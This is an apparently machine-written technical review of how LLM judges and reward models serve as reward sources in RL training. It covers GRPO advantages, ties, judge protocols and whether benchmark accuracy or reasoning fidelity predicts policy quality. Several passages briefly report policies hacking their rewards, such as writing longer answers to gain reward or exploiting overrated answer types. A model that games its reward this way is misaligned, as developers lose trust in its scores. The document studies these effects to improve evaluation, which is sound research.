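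When the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise can dominate the estimate of it. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't help, because it enlarges the gradient and the noise by the same factor. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

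Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, so it would compute advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22 for both judges at the start of this section. If the second judge's small gaps are exact, GRPO recovers the full signal from them.

Judges are noisy, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarges noise along with signal. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Suppose the judge adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. In the first group, the errors account for about 1% of the variance and almost never change the ranking. In the second, they account for half the variance, and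 the judge puts two neighbouring answers in the wrong order 24% of the time. GRPO still gives the two groups about the same weight.

The noise problem gets worse as answers become more alike. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in a prompt's estimated gradient under this kind of normalisation, and the bound is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Coarse scores add to the problem because a single point of random error can count as much as the difference between complete failure and complete success. If seven of eight answers get a 6 and one gets a 7, the advantages are the same as if seven had scored 0 and one had scored 10. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates them as −0.35 and +2.47 (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven).

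Leaving out the division has helped when rewards are graded and noisy. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and higher peak rewards without it. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which used a scalar reward model on open-ended prompts, leaving it out improved the quality and variety of the answers. It made little difference when the rewards were sparse and noise-free.

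With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards mainly changes how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of GRPO's update is then proportional to that standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, makes it proportional to the square of the standard deviation. A prompt on which one of eight answers passes therefore gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split prompt under GRPO, and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

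### Ties

Neither version can learn anything from the difference between two answers with the same reward. Zhang and colleagues, in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give the example of a group in which six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and the six equal answers account for 15 of them, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 54%. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation 0.26, which gives these advantages:

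| Reward | Number of answers | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | +0.47 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.56 |

The policy learns to avoid the worst answer, but it learns nothing about which of the six is best.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, skips groups in which all the answers receive the same reward. Adding artificial failures to a group of correct answers would make the advantages non-zero. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that adding one reward of zero to a group of eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.33, while adding eight zeros gives each +0.97. But the correct answers remain tied with one another, and the paper finds that larger advantages don't lead to better performance.

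Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria often produce ties. The rubric for the burn gives 5 of its 10 points for cool water and 3 for saying when to see a doctor. Two answers both recommend cool water, but one lists the signs of a serious burn and the other only says to see a doctor "if worried". A judge that accepts both pieces of advice about doctors gives each answer 8 points, or a reward of 0.8. If it instead rates that advice 9 out of 10 in the first answer and 4 out of 10 in the second, the rewards become 0.77 and 0.62.

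### Testing protocols by the policies they train

Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer verdicts like these train better policies, and whether a judge's accuracy predicts which instructions work best. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions using GRPO with eight answers per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or gpt-oss-20b. In the standard protocol, the judge took one criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then gave a true-or-false verdict. The larger gpt-oss-120b graded the trained policies on two test sets per field, giving 16 comparisons for each change to the protocol.

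To measure accuracy, the researchers collected answers from training and had three stronger models grade them against the rubrics. They used the majority vote as the "gold" label for true-or-false verdicts and the average for ratings.

Asking for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a true-or-false verdict gave the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. That isn't much evidence by itself. A coin would do at least as well 23% of the time, and the 16 comparisons come from only eight training settings, each tested twice. The results for the two judges look quite different, however:

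| | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which ratings gave the better policy | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Settings in which ratings were more accurate | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Ratings improved the policy most when the judge was gpt-oss-20b, even though they lowered that judge's measured accuracy. The accuracy figures for ratings and true-or-false verdicts aren't strictly comparable, because a rating one point away from the gold score still counts as 90% right, while a verdict gets no partial credit. If anything, this difference favours ratings, which makes gpt-oss-20b's lower accuracy with them more striking. Zhang and colleagues attribute the better policies to finer rewards, since ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight settings.

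Their experiment on critiques suggests that ties can't be the whole explanation. Putting the critique after the verdict gave the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, it beat the standard order in all eight, even though the standard order produced fewer ties in all four settings. Breaking a tie helps only if the judge gives the better answer the higher reward. Without critiques, gpt-oss-20b gave every answer the same reward in 39% of one policy's medical groups, compared with 6% in the standard order, yet the resulting policies scored almost the same.

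Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a mistake in the critique can lead it to the wrong verdict, which is plausible. But with Qwen2.5-3B, putting the critique last also beat asking for no critique in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. A critique can't improve a verdict that the judge has already written, so this advantage must come from the wording of the instructions or from chance.

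Judging all the criteria in one call uses less computation, but it produced the better policy in only 6 of 16 comparisons and lowered accuracy in 7 of 8 settings. For one policy on science questions, it raised the tie rate from 26% to 64%.

The study has two main limits. First, its policies are small, and a check with a 7-billion-parameter policy gave mixed results. Ratings did better in three of four comparisons, and putting the critique last beat the standard order in three of four but did much worse in the fourth (0.498 against 0.533). Second, the gold labels come from models instead of people or an answer key. One of the three labelling models, gpt-oss-120b, also graded the trained policies and belongs to the same family as one of the judges. Any preferences these models share could affect both the accuracy figures and the final scores.

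Judges also helped improve answers without any policy training. On average, picking the best of four answers raised scores by 7.8 points out of 100, and picking the best of forty raised them by 17.2. One round of revision with the judge's feedback helped in all eight settings. The judge saw the same rubric as the final grader, so these gains may be larger than a user without a rubric could expect.

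### Errors that help a policy learn

Ranking accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which errors actually slow a policy down. Their simplified policy has a number for each answer, the logit, which it converts into a probability. A higher logit relative to the others means a more likely answer. During training,

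growth rate of an answer's logit = p × (r − V)

where p is the answer's current probability, r its reward and V the policy's average reward. The term in brackets is the advantage, without GRPO's division. A rare answer gains slowly even if its advantage is large.

Suppose a policy gives a poor answer worth 0 with probability 0.69, a middling one worth 0.5 with probability 0.30, and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 0.01. With accurate rewards, the expected reward V is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.16. If the judge wrongly scores the middling answer 0, V falls to 0.01.

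| Answer | Probability | Advantage, accurate rewards | Logit growth, accurate rewards | Logit growth, middling answer scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.69 | −0.16 | −0.110 | −0.007 |
| Middling | 0.30 | +0.34 | +0.102 | −0.003 |
| Excellent | 0.01 | +0.84 | +0.008 | +0.010 |

The middling answer's logit grows about twelve times as fast as the excellent answer's when the rewards are accurate, but only the excellent answer's logit grows with the wrong reward.

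When the equations are solved numerically with accurate rewards, the probability of the middling answer climbs to about 99%, while that of the excellent one falls below 0.4% before it recovers. The excellent answer takes roughly 600 units of training time to pass 50%, compared with about 70 under the wrong reward. But the wrong reward helps only if training lasts long enough. After 50 units, the policy trained on accurate rewards has an average true value of 0.49, compared with 0.22 for the policy trained on the wrong reward.

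Initial reward variance would have predicted the wrong winner here, since it is about 0.059 with the accurate rewards and 0.010 with the inaccurate one. Shang and colleagues point out that the accurate rewards lose their variance during training, once the policy writes the middling answer nearly every time.

They sort errors into three kinds by their effect on training:

- **Harmful:** The judge gives a bad answer a high reward, which can lead to reward hacking. A middling reward for a bad answer can also do harm if the policy writes that answer often, because the policy may get stuck on it.
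- **Benign:** The judge gives a wrong reward that is still below the policy's average, so the answer generally doesn't become more likely. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect.
- **Beneficial:** The judge gives a low reward to a middling answer that would otherwise crowd out a better one.

The guarantee for improbable answers holds only when an answer's probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. A trick that appears in 2% of answers wouldn't qualify.

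The theory covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, exact gradients and very small steps. Shang and colleagues prove that accurate rewards can delay the policy by an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough. Their proof assumes the policy starts with more weight on the middling answer than in the example above. If p is the best answer's starting probability, training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with accurate rewards and at most on the order of p^(−1) with the error. The ratio between these bounds grows slowly, widening only about threefold when the best answer is a million times rarer.

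The simple growth rule also assumes that the answers have nothing in common, so making one more likely doesn't directly raise another's logit. That assumption is doubtful for a language model. An answer that recommends cool water but doesn't mention seeing a doctor shares most of its content with the best answer, so rewarding it may make the best answer more likely too. Shang and colleagues prove that if a middling answer is similar enough to the best one, giving it the lowest score can prevent the policy from ever reaching the best one. A developer therefore can't safely score all middling answers 0.

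To test the effect of partial credit, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could leave the policy satisfying only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the constraints were about equally easy at first, both rewards tended to work. Rubrics give partial credit by design, so a policy trained with one could also get stuck satisfying only the criteria it already meets.

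### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the theory to adjust ranking accuracy. Their harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average reward for that prompt. For example, if the average is 6 and the judge gives the better answer a 3 and the worse one a 4, ordinary accuracy counts an error but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training should make both answers less likely. If the worse answer gets an 8 instead, both measures count an error. The researchers also tried giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the policy is likely to write, but this didn't consistently help.

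They trained four policies with each of 13 scalar reward models, again using ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. The table below shows the rank correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward, calculated from their published results. The last two columns give the gain from InternLM2-1.8B and the range of gains from the other twelve reward models.

| Policy | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware accuracy | Gain with InternLM2 | Gain with the other twelve |
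|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.24 to 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | −1.95 | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.28 | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.97 | 2.01 to 2.26 |

Harm-aware accuracy did better for the two Llama policies and made almost no difference for the other two. With only 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. Most of the reward models also produced similar gains, so their order is hard to predict. Shang and colleagues conclude that evaluating reward models robustly remains an open problem.

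The results for InternLM2 show most clearly why a score for the reward source alone isn't enough. Its ordinary accuracy was 82.8% for all four policies, sixth best of the 13 reward models. Yet it was the best reward model for OLMo and the worst for the other three policies, two of which ended up worse than they started. Harm-aware accuracy takes the policy into account, but it did not clearly predict either failure. The training algorithm matters too, since compressing a judge's scores into a narrower range slows RLOO but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged if the scores are exact. How well a judge works as a reward source therefore depends on the starting policy and the training algorithm, so a developer has to test all three together.

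## Whether a judge's test score predicts the policy it trains

InternLM2 had respectable accuracy, but two policies trained on its rewards ended up worse than they started. InternLM2 may be an exception, or accuracy may generally be a poor predictor of training results. Telling which is true requires results from many reward sources.

A test has predictive validity for training if reward sources that score higher on it train better policies. To measure this, researchers train copies of one policy with different reward sources but the same prompts and algorithm. They then grade the trained policies with a measure other than the training rewards, and calculate the correlation between those grades and the test scores. Some studies use Spearman's correlation, which compares only rank order, and others use Pearson's, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.

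The sample size for this correlation is the number of reward sources. A test with 10,000 pairs can measure each judge's accuracy precisely, but a study that trains policies with six judges still has only six data points. These studies are small because each point requires a full training run. Accuracy on labelled pairs was already the standard test when Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) studied the question in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, but few researchers had examined how it relates to the trained policy.

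### Picking one answer or learning from all of them

A test may predict results well for best-of-N and badly for reinforcement learning, because the two use a judge's scores differently. Suppose a policy makes four attempts at fixing a software bug, and two of them work. Two invented judges score the attempts as follows, and the last two columns give the GRPO advantages:

| Attempt | Works? | Judge X | Judge Y | Advantage from X | Advantage from Y |
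|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | +1.13 | +0.99 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.85 | −1.65 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.85 | +0.55 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.13 | +0.11 |

Both judges rank attempt 1 first, so they are equally good for best-of-4. But training on judge Y's scores makes both failed attempts more likely and gives the largest penalty to a working one.

*SWE-RM* (2025) describes a real pair like this. Two verifiers for software agents were about equally good at putting a working attempt first, but one was poor at separating working attempts from failing ones and gave misleading rewards in reinforcement learning. The paper recommends two measures in addition to the usual one. The first is the chance that a random working attempt outscores a random failing one, which is 100% for judge X and 50% for judge Y. The second is calibration, which means that attempts scored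 0.8 should work about 80% of the time.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of whether test scores predict best-of-N results, is encouraging. Its test has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, a reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth covers questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one right answer to another. Most of the prompts come from unpublished conversations with chatbots, which keeps the test separate from the benchmarks used to measure results.

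Malik and colleagues then had one model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven other benchmarks, covering maths, coding, factual questions and instruction following. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer to each prompt. The reward models' test scores and the average quality of their picks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.91, but it should be somewhat wider because some of the reward models are variants that the researchers trained from the same few base models and datasets. Scores on the maths part of the test predicted results in maths and coding especially well.

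*PRMB* (2026), a much smaller study that tests reward models on long counselling conversations, points to the same conclusion. Its ranking of the models had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with their best-of-N results, which were measured by how closely the chosen replies resembled a real counsellor's. The correlation for RewardBench 2 was 0.63. The published p-values imply that there were only nine reward models, so a few of them changing places in the ranking would account for the difference, which is no reason to prefer one test to the other.

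### What happens to the prediction in training

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which supplied two of the tests for J1, was the first benchmark explicitly linked to the results of tuning. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a less expensive substitute for a full training run. They measured reward models with 12 metrics in 12 domains, used those models to tune language models, and let members of the public vote on the results. According to its announcement post, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, PPE contains 16,038 pairs with human votes and 2,555 prompts that each have 32 answers marked right or wrong.

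The tuning method limits what we can conclude from this experiment about reinforcement learning. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that Frick and colleagues used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers. The policy doesn't write new answers for the reward model to grade during training, so it can't find by trial and error the kinds of answers that the reward model overrates. In that respect the experiment is closer to best-of-N than to GRPO or PPO.

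Malik and colleagues used PPO with 17 scalar reward models, starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version trained on the same preference data with DPO, scored 60.3. The reward models with the lowest test scores produced weak policies, but above that level the relation flattened out. Reward models with test scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that performed roughly as well as the DPO version.

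Part of this plateau may come from how Malik and colleagues chose which policies to report. For each reward model, they took the best checkpoint from any point in training, across a range of settings. If a policy improves for a while and then starts to exploit its reward model, this method records only the peak. The results therefore suggest that many reward models can take a policy to a similar peak, but they don't show that continued training against those models is equally safe.

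Some of the reward models with the highest test scores fell well below the plateau. Malik and colleagues trace this to a mismatch with the policy. The Tulu policy and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model, but different developers tuned them differently. Reward models that started from Llama Instruct did noticeably worse at training the Tulu policy than those that started from Tulu itself, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy didn't close the gap. Reward models also did worse when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Benchmarks other than RewardBench 2 failed in the same way. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

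This advice seems to conflict with the advice to choose a judge from outside the policy's model family to avoid self-preference, but the two rest on different evidence. Malik and colleagues tested scalar reward models, which may score text more reliably when it resembles what their base model was trained to produce. A large prompted judge has been trained on far more varied text, so coming from the same model family as the policy may matter less for it.

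NVIDIA's engineers ran into the same difficulty with prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the engineers drew the policy's prompts from the reward model's own data. They also compared four scalar reward models, which they built from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each:

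| Size of reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0% |
| 14 billion | 93.2% |
| 32 billion | 93.6% |
| 72 billion | 95.2% |

The policy trained with the largest reward model scored highest on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, after an adjustment for length and formatting. It also scored about 3 points higher on competition maths than the policy trained with the smallest reward model. The latter policy had learned to get more reward by writing longer answers, so its ArenaHard score depended heavily on whether the adjustment was made.

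The top-scoring reward model also trained the best policy here, though NVIDIA calls RewardBench a useful but imperfect proxy. Its engineers had found that low scores typically led to poor policies, but that the highest score didn't guarantee the best one. They suspect that small gains above 90% no longer matter much and that resistance to reward hacking matters more. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it included only four reward models, and their test scores rose with their size.

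Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, are more optimistic about their own test, which measures whether a reward model can tell what a particular user wants. In each pair, both answers are accurate and relevant, but only one addresses that user's needs. They used six scalar reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and to train it with PPO. They call accuracy on their test a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model steers a policy. The Spearman correlations were 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older tests. With six reward models, however, all of these correlations are consistent with a true value of zero.

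Much of the weakness in the correlation comes from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy of the six (54%) but trained the second-best policy. Without it, the correlation for PPO would be 0.9. Ma and colleagues' confidence intervals are narrow because each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs per domain. But these intervals show only how precisely they measured each reward model, not how another reward model would behave.

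The policies' scores also look unstable. The untrained policy averaged 0.136 across three subject areas. After training with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions but 0.043 on the arts and 0.022 on society. Skywork's accuracy ranged only from 67% to 72% across the three areas, so it can't explain these differences. Ma and colleagues switched off the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point, which may have let some runs collapse.

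Raising a single judge's test score can also do little to improve the policy it trains. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that training a small verifier for maths answers raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. After long training with this verifier, the policy's rewards surged, but even its best checkpoint was little better than a policy trained with a rule-based checker.

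### Equal scores, different policies

Lai and colleagues ran the most direct test of generative reward models. They began with two that looked interchangeable: Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model that they prompted to compare answers, and RRM-32B, the larger version of the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*.

| Accuracy on | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (expert preferences) | 74.1% | 74.7% |
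| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. For every prompt, another model had written a reference answer in advance. The policy earned +1 if the judge preferred its answer to the reference and −1 otherwise. It also got −1 if its answer was longer than the reference by more than a set limit, which fell from 60% for short references to 40% for long ones.

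The rewards rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues periodically tested the policies on eight benchmarks in maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse. A developer would not have seen this decline coming from the judges' accuracy scores or the reward curves.

Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and some advice in a bulleted list, and the other lectures the user on the physiology of anxiety. A judge picks the first answer because bullet points are easier to scan. The verdict is right, but the first answer is better mainly because it is sympathetic. Lai and colleagues call a right verdict for the wrong reasons "spurious correctness". In training,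 a judge that really chose on this basis would reward bulleted lists with or without sympathy.

They define two measures:

spurious correctness = (right verdicts with wrong reasons) / (all right verdicts)

fidelity = (right verdicts with right reasons) / (all verdicts)

Fidelity equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness), where spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts that had the wrong reasons. On HelpSteer3, that share was 59% for RRM-32B, so its fidelity was 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%. For Qwen3-14B the share was 40%, which gives a fidelity of 44.5%. The two models differed by 14 points in fidelity even though they differed by less than one point in accuracy.

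Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for every pair to decide which reasons were right. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the human experts' comments. The other two datasets had only labels, so Gemini was given the correct label and explained it. Gemini then picked out the decisive points in each reference explanation and checked whether the judge had named them. A vague remark that one answer was more detailed didn't count.

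### The correlation with fidelity

Lai and colleagues then trained their own judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Some earned a reward whenever the verdict matched the label, which is the usual method. The R-Align judges earned it only when the reasons matched as well. To save money, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b to check the reasons. They then trained a policy with each judge. In the table, "general" averages three conversational benchmarks and "technical" averages four in maths, science and coding. The overall average also includes an instruction-following benchmark.

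| Judge | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Fidelity, HelpSteer3 | Policy, overall | Policy, technical | Policy, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | n/a | n/a | 53.9 | 64.2 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 39.5% | 58.1 | 62.8 | 59.6 |
| 8B, trained on labels | 72.9% | 40.4% | 57.6 | 59.5 | 64.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 47.8% | 59.7 | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 44.5% | 59.1 | 62.6 | 64.4 |
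| 14B, trained on labels | 75.5% | 40.1% | 59.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 30.6% | about 54.8 | n/a | n/a |

(Lai and colleagues don't tabulate the policy trained with RRM-32B. An overall score of about 54.8 reproduces all their correlations between accuracy and policy performance.)

Across the seven trained policies, the Pearson correlation with the policy's overall score was 0.37 for HelpSteer3 accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity. The other two datasets gave similar results, and Lai and colleagues conclude that fidelity is a far better predictor than accuracy.

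With only seven points, both correlations are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals run from −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy and from 0.68 to 0.99 for fidelity, so they overlap. Both correlations come from the same policies, however, so comparing them properly requires a test that allows for this. Williams's test does, and it gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that the correlations differ.

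The contrast also depends heavily on RRM-32B, the judge whose failure prompted the investigation. Recalculating the correlations without it gives:

| Dataset | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all seven | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

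Fidelity stays ahead on all three, but accuracy no longer looks useless. Excluding the two R-Align judges as well makes the HelpSteer3 correlation higher for accuracy (0.92) than for fidelity (0.42). Four policies are too few to support a conclusion of their own, but they show that fidelity's lead comes from one failed judge and two judges that the researchers had trained to have high fidelity.

RRM-32B differs from the other judges in its model family as well as its reasons. It is the only one of the seven that doesn't come from the Qwen3 family, to which the policy also belongs. Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch can ruin training with a scalar reward model, even one with a high test score. Position bias could also be a cause. It was severe in the smaller judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, although the larger one may show less of it.

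The outcome measure also has a weakness. Every policy in the table got worse on the technical benchmarks, and the overall gains came almost entirely from the conversational benchmarks, which language models grade. A judge scores high on fidelity when it gives the reasons a strong language model would give, so fidelity may partly predict which policies other strong language models will rate highly.

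### Who decides which reasons are right

Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges against them. When it was the judge being tested, 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 counted as spurious, the lowest rate of any model. That rate must be low partly because the model was agreeing with its own explanations.

The labels without comments pose a bigger problem. On PPE Preference, Gemini's own verdicts matched only 62.7% of the labels, so for more than a third of the pairs it had to write a "correct" explanation for a choice that contradicted its own verdict. If the voters preferred an answer for a reason missing from Gemini's explanation, a judge that found the true reason would fail the check.

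Lai and colleagues acknowledge that good reference reasons require either costly human work or a strong model, and that a pair can have more than one valid explanation. They reply that the second problem is small in practice because strong models from different companies converge. On HelpSteer3, the spurious share was 11.7% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning on. This is a good answer to the worry that fidelity measures only resemblance to Gemini's phrasing, but it doesn't show whether strong models converge on the reasons people had or on the reasons language models tend to give.

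To check Gemini, human annotators also examined 53 of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts and decided whether its reasons matched the reference. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs. (F1 combines the share of Gemini's approvals that the annotators agreed with and the share of the annotators' approvals that Gemini also gave.) This is reassuring, but less than the score of 0.90 might imply, because a checker that approved everything would score 0.75 if 60% of the reasons matched, as Gemini's own figures for this judge suggest. The annotators only compared the judge's reasons with the reference reasons, so the exercise tested Gemini's matching, not the quality of the reference reasons.

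*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges give the same reasons as human experts. They used GPT-5 to split the experts' written explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points. Rationale consistency is the average share of these points that a judge also makes. In one pair, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips. The expert made four points, including that one answer omits the product's name and exceeds the length limit. OpenAI's o3 made three of the four. The smaller o3-mini made none and praised the other answer's emoji instead, but both judges reached the correct verdict.

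The choice of checker hardly affected the results. Scores from a fairly weak model and from DeepSeek-R1 agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), presumably because matching short points is easy. The ranking of judges stayed fairly similar on creative writing with a different group of annotators (Spearman correlation 0.85). Even the best models found only about 40% of the human points, far below the fidelity of Gemini and GPT-5 measured by Gemini's standard.

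### Do the written reasons cause the verdict?

Both groups treat a judge's reasons as evidence of how it decides, but a language model can give reasons that don't reflect how it reached its verdict. For example, when Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for its reasons and not for its verdicts, it learned to list good reasons and then give verdicts that contradicted them.

Ordinary training on labels also seems to weaken the connection between a judge's verdicts and its reasons. It lowered the rationale consistency of one of Wang and colleagues' judges from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. They suspect that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right verdicts with flawed critiques were common when models compared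 two answers but rare when they solved maths problems. A maths problem has many possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom reaches the correct one.

If a judge's reasons only justify its decisions and don't shape them, fidelity could still help a developer choose between judges, since a measure can predict an outcome without causing it. But training the judge to give better reasons might improve its explanations without changing its decisions.

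The training results suggest that better reasons help. The cleanest comparison is between the two 8-billion-parameter judges that Lai and colleagues trained from the same model with the same data. The judges' accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on any of the three datasets, yet the policy trained with the R-Align judge scored 2.1 points higher overall. Accuracy can't explain that difference. It could be due to chance, because each figure comes from a single training run, or to the extra information that the R-Align judge received from reasons written by a much stronger model.

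Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a larger Qwen judge. The policy trained with a judge rewarded for both its reasons and its verdicts scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained with a judge rewarded for verdicts alone. On other hard prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. But the judge rewarded for both was also more accurate on JudgeBench, at 82.0% against 75.7%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have picked the same judge.

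### Why accuracy might predict so little

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. The low end of their results supports this, as does NVIDIA's experience. "Necessary" is a little too strong, because InternLM2-1.8B scored close to chance on the personalised test and still trained one of the best policies in that setting. The model may have rewarded qualities that the test deliberately held equal. The conclusion still works as a rule of thumb, since a poor score on relevant pairs is a good reason to reject a judge, but a high score is only a weak reason to choose one.

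Lai and colleagues favour a different explanation, that current tests measure the wrong thing. If sympathy and bullet points always occur together in the test responses, counting a judge's verdicts can't show which one it rewards. A policy that can produce either one alone will learn whichever the judge rewards. This explanation is plausible, but there is also some support for other attempts to improve accuracy as a measure. Shang and colleagues found that their harm-aware version usually predicts better, though sometimes still weakly. In the comparison of judging protocols on medical and science questions, a change that lowered one judge's measured accuracy improved most of the policies it trained. It remains uncertain whether fidelity is the right replacement for accuracy.

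The third possibility is that the judges in these studies are too similar for any relation to show. Suppose each point of accuracy really adds 0.2 points to a policy's score, while everything else about the judge and the run shifts the score by a standard deviation of 1 point. If the judges' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected correlation is

(0.2 × 10) / √((0.2 × 10)² + 1²) = 0.89

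The HelpSteer3 scores of the seven judges in the study by Lai and colleagues have a standard deviation of only 1.35 points. With this narrow spread and the same underlying relation, the expected correlation falls to 0.26, below the 0.37 they observed. Fidelity varied more than five times as much among these judges, so a relation was easier to detect with that measure.

The studies differ a good deal in the range they cover:

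| Study | Reward sources used in RL | Range of test scores | Relation to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | 49.8 to 68.5 on the plateau, some lower | Weak policies at the low end, then flat |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 4 | 92.0 to 95.2 | Top scorer best, no guarantee in general |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 54.4 to 70.9 | 0.37 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | 72.9 to 76.3 | 0.37 |

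A narrow range of test scores could explain the weak correlation in the last row, but not the plateau in the first, which spans nearly 19 points. NVIDIA's range is also wider than it looks, since a rise from 92.0% to 95.2% removes about 40% of the errors. Even where the range is narrow, a developer choosing between judges with accuracies of 74% and 75% gains little from knowing that a judge with 55% would have been worse.

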